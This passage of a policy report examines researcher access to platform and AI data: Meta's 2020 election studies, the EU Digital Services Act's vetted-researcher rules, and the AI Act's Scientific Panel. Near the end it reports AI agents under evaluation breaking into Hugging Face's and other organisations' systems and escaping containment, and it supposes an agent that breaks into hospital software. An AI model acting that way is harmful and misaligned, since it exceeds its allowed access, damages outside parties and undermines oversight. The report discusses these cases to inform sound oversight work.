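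In September 2021 the data turned out to include only about half of Facebook's American users, as The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported. These were the users who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, so anyone who had used the data to estimate how much false news an average American saw had been studying people with an unusual interest in politics. The flawed data had gone to at least 110 researchers, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*.

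Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the data with figures on popular posts that Facebook had just made public, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook blamed a technical fault, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that it was deliberate. Vouching for the data was one of the commission's main jobs, and its members had confidential access to Facebook's systems, but the person who found the error was an outsider with a second source to check against.

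An AI assessor who receives a model through a private connection has the same difficulty, since the model may not be the one that customers get. Meta, for example, put a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. Once a model is on sale, the assessor can send the same questions to both versions and compare the answers, but before release there is no public version to test against.

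### The 2020 election study

For the 2020 US presidential election, academics went further and ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University (NYU) led the 17-member academic team. King and Persily had recommended them to the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer and described how the project worked in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

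| Part of the work | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Funding | Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from it |
| Choice of experiments | The academics designed them, but Meta would not let them invent new features to test |
| Data on individual users | Meta's staff held the raw data, while the academics checked code and followed some analyses on a shared screen |
| Analysis and wording | The lead academic authors had the final say |
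| Publication | Meta could not block results, but it could refuse work on privacy or legal grounds |

The researchers also pre-registered their studies, which means they filed their analysis plans publicly before they had the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the convenient ones. Researchers may depart from a plan if they say so, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the team disclosed three dozen departures in one of the project's studies. Together with the publication agreement, pre-registration gave good protection against Meta burying a result it disliked, but no protection against Meta influencing which questions the team could ask.

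The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reported an experiment on 23,377 American adults who had agreed to take part. For three months around the election, half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what they saw, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. They also saw less uncivil language and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes chosen in advance, such as hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects, of 0.12 standard deviations or less.

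Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced users' algorithmic feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. Users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts did not reduce polarisation either, though it left users knowing less about politics.

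In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who stopped using the platform, a more awkward result for Meta. The result was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.015), but not after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they measured (q = 0.076). When a study measures many outcomes, a few will appear significant by chance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta had used a much looser threshold, p < 0.1, in its own research on how Facebook benefits well-being. The correction is good practice, so their criticism seems to me to apply more to Meta's internal work than to the election study.

 

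Three months is also a short time to look for changes in polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect effects that had built up over years of use, and that showing people more like-minded content might do more harm than showing them less does good. Wagner adds that hostility between parties is least likely to fall during an election campaign.

Meta expressed little such doubt in its own account of the findings. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner, some of the researchers and officials at the journal *Science* all objected that Meta was overstating or mischaracterising the findings. Wagner objected that hardly anyone had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted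 to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker protested. An AI developer that quotes an outside assessment in its launch announcement can similarly influence how people understand the findings, particularly if the assessor's report appears later.

### Independence by permission

Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In "Independence by Permission", his 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He concluded, however, that the project was not a model for future partnerships, since the academics were independent only because Meta allowed it.

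Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, a team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta told them they couldn't have it. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project was working with. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. An AI assessor could have the same problem when asking whether a developer has tested for one particular ability. The developer might accurately answer no, even if it had worrying results from a closely related test. Asking for a list of every test the developer has run would be safer.

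Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The recommendation had an innocent reason, since these experiments were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the plan. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation when at least 13 papers were still to come. Order matters even more in a short AI assessment. An evaluator with only four days, as SecureBio had with Astra, may complete only the tests that the developer makes easiest to run.

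Refusing Meta's money helped the academics' credibility, and they could do without it because their universities had their own resources. Wagner doubts that researchers in many other countries could do the same. The African evaluators whom Adan and colleagues studied would probably struggle to refuse such funding, because they rely on short grants and credits.

### The dispute over the emergency changes

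During the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its feed algorithm to limit harmful content, including false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes in their paper. Their control group was meant to show the effects of the ordinary algorithm, but it received an emergency version for part of the study.

A team led by Przemek Grabowicz of University College Dublin raised the problem in *Science* in September 2024 (University College Dublin, *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study*, 2024). In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, the team showed that the emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group, so readers might have concluded that Facebook's algorithm normally filters out more misinformation than it does. The problem affects Nyhan and colleagues' comparison less because both of their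 groups kept an algorithmic feed, but their results may not apply to ordinary times either.

*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that the study's researchers acknowledged that the changes could have affected the results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and that both the company and its academic partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. If Meta did tell the academics, that was not enough, because readers needed the information too.

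Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. The comparison implies that Meta wanted to influence the study, but the evidence doesn't show that, and Meta had an obvious reason to act in the weeks after a disputed election. Whatever Meta's motive, the result is uninformative about normal conditions, and nobody can rerun the 2020 experiment. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies.

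Hosted AI models can also change without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. To keep that from spoiling an assessment, the developer could freeze the version under test or give the assessor a dated list of every change to publish with the results.

### Ad Observatory

Two NYU researchers, Damon McCoy and doctoral candidate Laura Edelson, collected data on political advertising from Facebook's users, without needing the company's cooperation. Volunteers for their project, Ad Observatory, installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them to a public database. The extension also recorded information about why Facebook had shown a person a particular advert, which the company did not publish, according to Common Dreams (2021). The researchers could use this data to check Facebook's own public archive of adverts, and Edelson said they had found systemic flaws in the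 archive.

Two weeks before the 2020 election, Facebook sent Edelson and McCoy a cease-and-desist letter. They carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its official data tools (Wagner and Nix, 2021, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*). Facebook said that the extension collected data without authorisation and put people's privacy at risk, and that the company had spent months offering the team a safer form of access. The objection had some basis, because the extension did collect usernames and links to profiles, but the volunteers had chosen to install it.

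Facebook also suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had required it to act. The FTC rejected this within days. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg that the claim was inaccurate, which Facebook had by then acknowledged. Levine added that efforts to shield targeted advertising from scrutiny ran counter to the agency's mission.

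The FTC's letter did not oblige Facebook to restore the accounts. In *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation* (2021), Edelson and McCoy wrote that they had paused investigations into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook had objected to one method of collecting data, but suspending the accounts also stopped work that relied on tools it had approved. If an AI developer suspended a laboratory's access over one project, the laboratory's other projects could likewise stop.

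### The withdrawal of research tools

In the mid-2010s, most platforms let researchers collect data automatically through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and by 2025, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, most offered researchers little or none. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow what was spreading on its platforms. X, formerly Twitter, ended its affordable options for academics and told some of them to delete their existing data or pay $42,000 a month.

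Even while the tools existed, their terms could distort research. Platforms typically required researchers to delete any post that the platform had removed. This protects users' privacy, but it also removes much of the worst material, so a study that follows the rule will underestimate how much harmful content there was. A study of AI misuse would underestimate it for the same reason if the developer shared chat records only after removing those that broke its rules.

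Meta has also replaced open tools with selective partnerships. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe one in which four laboratories receive data about teenage users but are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta has studied that question itself and found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The four laboratories cannot check that finding with the data they receive.

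### Where the comparison with AI fails

Heiss and Freiling argue that social media companies have unusual control over research because only they have the data. In the food and drug industries, academics can often produce their own data. For example, a chemist can buy a soft drink and measure its sugar content.

Researchers can study a released AI model more independently than they can study Facebook, because anyone with an account can generate new data by asking the model questions. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs in a similar way. Academics can also run experiments on people without the developer's help, by recruiting volunteers, giving them different versions of a chatbot through the developer's API, and keeping the conversations with their consent. The privacy problems that delayed Social Science One hardly arise when the tester writes the prompts.

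The comparison holds much better for questions about how people use AI. A tester can find out whether a chatbot will help plan a fraud, but not how many customers have asked it to or how often it agreed. Those answers are in the company's chat records, which, like Facebook's data, contain people's private information. Developers also have exclusive control over unreleased models, most training data and the weights of closed models. Heiss and Freiling propose legally requiring platforms to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for those whom regulators have approved.

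## Access by law: the European Union's vetted-researcher procedure

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". The Commission's list includes services run by Meta, Google, X and TikTok, and the latest update, in August 2026, added ChatGPT (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 obliges these companies to give data to outside researchers. A regulator can order a company to hand the data over, whereas nobody could overrule Facebook when it withheld something in the voluntary partnerships.

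### Public and non-public data

Article 40 gives researchers two rights, which differ in the data they cover and in who decides on a request. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers have had this right since 2023 and apply directly to the company. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), both academics and people at non-profit organisations can apply. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the data they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental well-being.

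Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see, and a regulator must approve applicants as vetted researchers before they can get it. Nobody could apply until late October 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) came into force. It is a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts to carry out a law. Its examples of what researchers may request include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, records of content moderation, and the results of tests on features that the company has not yet released.

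The public-data right has a longer history, which shows what can happen when companies judge the requests themselves. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. The Commission's reasoning applies beyond X. According to *Digital Services Act*, a 2026 article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission considers a delay of more than two months unlawful and holds that researchers who meet the conditions may scrape (automatically collect) public content without asking the company first.

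Researchers can also go to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. The court confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based. In July, two years after its preliminary findings against X, the Commission accepted the company's promises to make access free, speed up its decisions and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, is cautious about the promises because a tracker that researchers maintain listed no case in which X had granted direct access.

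### One application, up to the regulator's decision

Under paragraph 4, the company no longer chooses the researchers. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened to one of the earliest applications, which came from a legal scholar and two computer scientists at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably return, and for non-public material such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

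Applicants have to meet seven conditions, which the Irish media regulator sets out in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information.
5. The data and the period of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to it.
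6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures a company takes against them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Applicants can prove their affiliation with an employment contract, and a signed declaration can be enough to show commercial independence. The delegated act covers only commercial interests relevant to the specific project, so a laboratory with an unrelated grant from the company might pass. The funding rule is more demanding, because applicants must name each funder and give the amount, nature and duration of its contribution. For data security, they must identify what could go wrong and say how they would prevent it. A request for personal data also needs a legal basis under EU privacy law.

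Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. The Dutch team applied to the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. But TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to make the decision. It had 80 working days to decide, and it refused the application on 19 February 2026.

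The team had failed five of the seven conditions. It had not adequately justified the data and time frames, shown that its security was sufficient, or explained what it would publish and how it would protect personal data in those publications. It had said too little about its commercial independence. It had also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because the documents were in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. A refused applicant has 14 days to request a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's text of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*.

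### From approval to publication

If the Dutch team had succeeded, Coimisiún na Meán would have sent TikTok a reasoned request, a formal demand that states what data the company must provide, when access starts and ends, and the conditions. The regulator also publishes an overview on the portal, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

TikTok could then have asked for changes, either because it did not have the data or because sharing them would create a significant vulnerability. The regulator decides whether the company has backed up its claim. A company cannot automatically refuse on commercial grounds, though these may justify stricter security. This matters for AI developers, who often cite trade secrets when they refuse access to outsiders.

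A company that disagrees with the regulator's ruling can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and it can choose whether to invite the researcher. If the two sides reach no agreement, the regulator's ruling stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

| Step | Time limit in the delegated act |
|---|---|
| Regulator approves or refuses the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons and a new date |
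| Company proposes mediation after the ruling on its requested changes | 5 working days |
| Company and regulator agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the proposal |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days from its start |
| Company notifies the regulator that it has given or ended access | 3 working days |

A case that used all the time allowed for the decision and mediation would take 145 working days, or 29 weeks. The regulator's ruling on the requested changes would add more time, and a lawsuit could too. A chatbot developer may replace the model under study in that time, though the old records would still be useful if the developer had kept them.

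The regulator also decides how the researchers will access the data. The company may send them a copy, or the researchers may have to log in to a secure system and work on the data there. The operator of such a system must give each researcher a separate identity, record who does what, and provide enough computing power for the project.

Several rules address problems that researchers had with social media companies. The company must supply the documents needed to understand the data, including logs of changes, which might have revealed Meta's emergency adjustments during the 2020 election study. It may not limit standard analytical tools or make researchers delete data in ways that hinder the work, unless the reasoned request specifies this. But the rules do not ensure that the data are complete. Stravato Emes cites studies in which platforms' existing research tools left out about half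 of what Instagram's Explore feed showed users and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed.

The delegated act gives companies no right to approve the findings, which is a large improvement on an ordinary consultancy contract. But the regulator can make access conditional on a confidentiality agreement, and other academics may be unable to check an analysis because the researchers cannot share the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi think the most sensitive studies may need new forms of peer review.

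### The first year

Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, although the Irish regulator had expected a high volume. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that most were for data from social media companies and some concerned AI features. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, submitted one of the first, asking Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews.

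No vetted researcher seems to have announced receiving any data by early autumn 2026. In the middle of the year, the law firm Matheson knew of one reported refusal and wrote that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet issued a reasoned request. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate AI Overviews. This is weak evidence that Google has delivered anything, because AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request. The portal is the best place to look for the first success, because regulators must publish every reasoned request there.

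Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves for the refusal of their application. They had prepared it like a grant proposal, although it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They had also applied before the regulators published much guidance. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. If several universities take part, they also need contracts with one another and an agreement on who is liable for a leak. Few researchers have easy access to all these people, so the procedure probably favours large, well-staffed universities.

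Two of the team's three members had discussed in detail how the procedure would work during an earlier pilot. If people with that experience failed five conditions, newcomers are likely to struggle too. Goanta and Iamnitchi still support strict rules for such sensitive data. They worry most that incomplete applications will create a backlog in Ireland, where most of the very large platforms are based.

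### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the act's strictest rules. The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT can answer a prompt by searching the web, so the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that meets the definition. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued six months earlier that the definition covers ChatGPT because a written answer is as much a result as a list of links.

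ChatGPT's search function clearly met the size test, with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for an annual independent audit, answer requests for data and keep a public archive of the adverts it plans to show in ChatGPT in Europe. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, and OpenAI could do the same.

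The act may cover more than ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether it also covers the many conversations that never involve a web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. That precedent seems to help OpenAI if it wants to keep ordinary chats outside the act.

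Designation depends on how many people use a service, not on the abilities of the model behind it. A developer with a more dangerous model but too few users in the EU to be designated would have no duty under Article 40. The article covers Google's AI Overviews because they are part of Google Search, which the Commission had already designated.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

Suppose two academics at a French university want to know how often ChatGPT misinformed people about how to vote in the spring 2027 French presidential election, and whether OpenAI's safeguards reduced the errors. They can ask ChatGPT their own questions from an ordinary account and count the mistakes, but only OpenAI has records of what voters asked and what answers they got. The academics therefore apply for vetted access to those records.

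No published decision seems to settle what Article 40 covers at an AI company, so the table gives an interpretation of the rules rather than established law.

| Request | Likely to succeed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly numbers of questions about voting, with the sources that ChatGPT's search function cited | Probably | These are usage data from the designated service and bear on a listed risk |
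| A sample of those conversations, with names removed | Possibly | People may still be identifiable, so the regulator would probably require a secure system |
| Dates of changes to the election safeguards, and OpenAI's tests of them | Probably | The law covers research into whether a company's measures against risks work |
| Conversations about voting that involved no web search | Unclear | It depends on whether the chat function falls under the act |
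| Use of a model that OpenAI has not released | Probably not | The right is to data, and a model that nobody uses yet has had no effect on voters |
| The model's weights | Probably not | The academics do not need them to count wrong answers, and a leak could do great harm |

OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, which would help the academics word their requests. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and the academics may ask for data it omits. But because OpenAI would write the catalogue, they could still miss a record they had no reason to think existed.

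Researchers' access may depend heavily on the meaning of "data", which neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to limit access to anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. A researcher could use the same gap to argue that a model's weights are data, since they are a set of numbers. This would be easier to argue for a study that needed the weights, such as a search for a hidden backdoor. The researcher would still have to connect the backdoor to a systemic risk in the EU, and OpenAI could object that sharing the weights would create a serious vulnerability.

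The delegated act lists tests of new features before deployment among the data that researchers may request, so they may be able to get some information about unreleased models. The academics might obtain OpenAI's own results from testing a new search feature. They could read about the tests but not run any themselves, which would be a form of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

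The same limit would affect a study of weapons. Public security is one of the listed systemic risks, so a researcher could plausibly ask how many people had sought ChatGPT's help with a weapon and how often a filter blocked the answer. But the procedure probably wouldn't let the researcher find out what the model could do with the filters off, which assessors of frontier models often most want to know.

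The academics would also have to wait. If they applied in early February 2027, the regulator's decision would be due around the end of May, after the election. If OpenAI objected and mediation took as long as the rules permit, the academics might not see any data until September. This delay would be acceptable for a study of what went wrong, but the data would arrive too late to help protect voters in that election.

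The public-data right in paragraph 12 is quicker but may give researchers little, because most chatbot conversations are private. It is unclear whether answers that ChatGPT generates only on request count as publicly accessible data. If they do, academics who send ChatGPT automated questions about systemic risks could have much better legal protection in the EU than the voluntary safe harbours provide.

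### The AI Act, the UK and the United States

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, but it gives academics no comparable right. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to help, including members of the act's scientific panel. An academic may therefore gain access if the office appoints her, but she cannot apply for access to pursue her own research question.

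In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a scheme that would give researchers information about online safety, but does not itself create one. In September 2026, Boutopoulou (2026) still called for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. She had led a report for a taskforce on the subject, so she was defending her own recommendations. Her example was a set of protections for teenagers that Meta had agreed to introduce in the United States and that the British government expected in the UK too. Without Meta's data, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether these protections worked.

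The US Congress has considered the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act but has not passed it. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, would review proposals, and platforms would have to provide data for the ones it approved.

American and British academics can try the EU's procedure. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers anywhere can qualify if they study risks in the EU and meet the other conditions. Personal data that leave the EU need additional legal safeguards, and the need to check these is one reason the delegated act allows a regulator to take more than 80 working days.

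## Independent scientific panels that advise regulators and governments

The EU's procedure for vetted researchers suits an academic who has her own research question and can wait for data. Under the AI Act, academics can instead join a Scientific Panel, which advises the officials who enforce the act and can alert them to a dangerous model. Two other panels review research for governments in general. A panel member can reach policymakers faster than the author of a journal article, but others largely decide what evidence she sees and what happens to her advice.

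### Choosing 60 experts

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They mainly advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The European Commission recruited for its AI Scientific Panel through an open call, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for independence from every AI provider. Applicants also had to prove expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from model evaluation to measuring the computing used in training. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026).

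Nationality rules further narrowed the choice of panel members. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), each EU country gets between one and three seats, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that a qualified person applies. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the panel. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, blamed the quotas on pressure from member states and doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert in such a young field.

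Every EU country got a seat. The European Commission's list of members includes 49 nationals of the favoured countries, one more than the minimum of 48, so the quota probably kept some outsiders off the panel. But the quota is based on nationality, not on where members work, so a small country with few experts at home could fill its seat with one working abroad. Only one of the three Italians works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, and the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, holds Ireland's only seat and also works at Cambridge.

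The list of members does not name employers, and the Commission states only that most members work in academia, which would mean at least 31. According to announcements by the European AI research network ELLIS (2026), the University of Cambridge and others, at least 12 members hold university posts. Three are at Cambridge, and one each is at Oxford, Linköping, Amsterdam, the Basque Country, Saarland, Gdańsk, Toronto, Hamburg and Sapienza in Rome. Two more members work at research institutes in Tübingen. Others, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, come from organisations that test models. Another member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI.

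### Interests, pay and time

The regulation bars members from working for an AI provider during their term and from having any contract with a provider that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) instead bars all contracts with providers. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription, so the regulation's wording is more workable.

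Applicants also had to declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. The form covers the previous five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and advisory roles. It also covers support for the applicant or their research institution, so a professor has to consider her university's funding from a developer even if none of it reached her laboratory. Other questions concern shares, patents, public positions and close family.

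This is much stricter than the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist. Panel members must also report changes to their declared interests, including upcoming activities, which seems to cover a job offer from a developer. But a declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission can reject an applicant, or appoint her and exclude her from certain discussions, drafting work or votes.

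Members are reimbursed for travel, but the Commission pays them for their work only when they lead a task requested by the AI Office, as its rapporteur, or contribute to one. The regulation sets no number of working days, only an expectation of "the necessary effort". The Commission therefore doesn't pay a member who investigates a model on her own initiative, and her university will often be paying for her time.

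The rules protect the panel better from developers than from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and, on the panel's recommendation, the chair and vice-chair. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. One member may have roles in both the panel and the Commission. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate of Oxford has become Lead Scientific Adviser, and he was still on the list of panel members in November 2026.

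### What the panel can do

The panel's first power is to advise on which models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model that took less, based on factors such as its size and number of users. The panel can recommend a designation, but the Commission decides. Developers of models in either group must assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

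The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model seems to pose a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start preparing an alert without being asked. Issuing it requires a majority of the panel, which is 31 votes if all seats are filled.

The panel has to request a developer's documents through the Commission. A rapporteur needs the support of a third of the members (20) and must show that the task can't be done without the information and that the request covers only what the task requires. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and may refuse it. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see any documents the developer provides.

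Finally, the Commission may appoint panel members, among other experts, to evaluate a model. Only this one of the four powers could let an academic on the panel test a model with access the developer has not volunteered, but the regulation provides no laboratory or computing budget for the panel.

### One alert, from evidence to enforcement

Suppose a panel member who teaches computer security finds that a newly released AI agent can break into booking software that hospitals across Europe use. Her students tested the agent on a copy of the software, using an ordinary paid account, and it got in on six of 20 attempts. She wants to know whether the developer found the same problem before release.

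Only a panel member appointed as rapporteur can request the developer's test results. The regulation lets a member prepare an alert on her own initiative, but she apparently still needs the secretariat to appoint her before she can ask for documents. If it does, and 20 colleagues support her, the AI Office has two weeks to decide on the request. The regulation sets no deadline for the developer's reply.

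She then drafts the alert, with the developer's contact details, the facts and her reasons for suspecting a risk. Thirty-one members have to vote for it. Only the rapporteur and contributors can see the developer's documents, so most members may have to rely on her students' results and whatever she is allowed to tell them. An alert based on public experiments would be easier to pass than one based on confidential records, even if the records were more alarming.

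The AI Office has another two weeks to process the alert, although it can pause this period by asking for more evidence. An alert does not oblige it to act, so it may close the case. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can then demand information, have the model evaluated or require the developer to reduce the risk. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on these measures. The AI Office's final options are to remove the model from the market and fine the developer.

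In theory, this is far quicker than the procedure for vetted researchers. The AI Office's two decisions would take four weeks in total if the paperwork were complete. Recruiting 31 supporters, waiting for the developer and evaluating the model are the slow steps, and none of them has a fixed time limit.

### The first six months

No alert or evaluation has become public so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions neither and describes a panel that was still deciding what to work on first. The lack of a public alert is fairly weak evidence that there has been none, because the regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish doesn't expressly include alerts.

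The panel's first known contribution to enforcement was to suggest questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, and panel members suggested the questions afterwards. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

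These incidents had been in the news for weeks, so nobody needed a qualified alert to learn of them. The panel could still help by asking for *every* case, given the trouble academics had with narrow questions in Meta's election study. The Commission has not published the answers, so it is too early to judge how much the questions achieved.

The incidents also raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while their developer is still testing them, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act doesn't cover them, an alert from the panel could have no legal effect until the model is on sale, even if the model has already attacked a European company.

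Others want the EU to do more of its own checking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter called for the capacity to verify those claims, and for the Commission to use all its powers if the answers warrant it. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that Hungary wants a team of evaluators with security clearance. These governments evidently think a panel of part-time advisers is not enough.

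### Two panels that review the research

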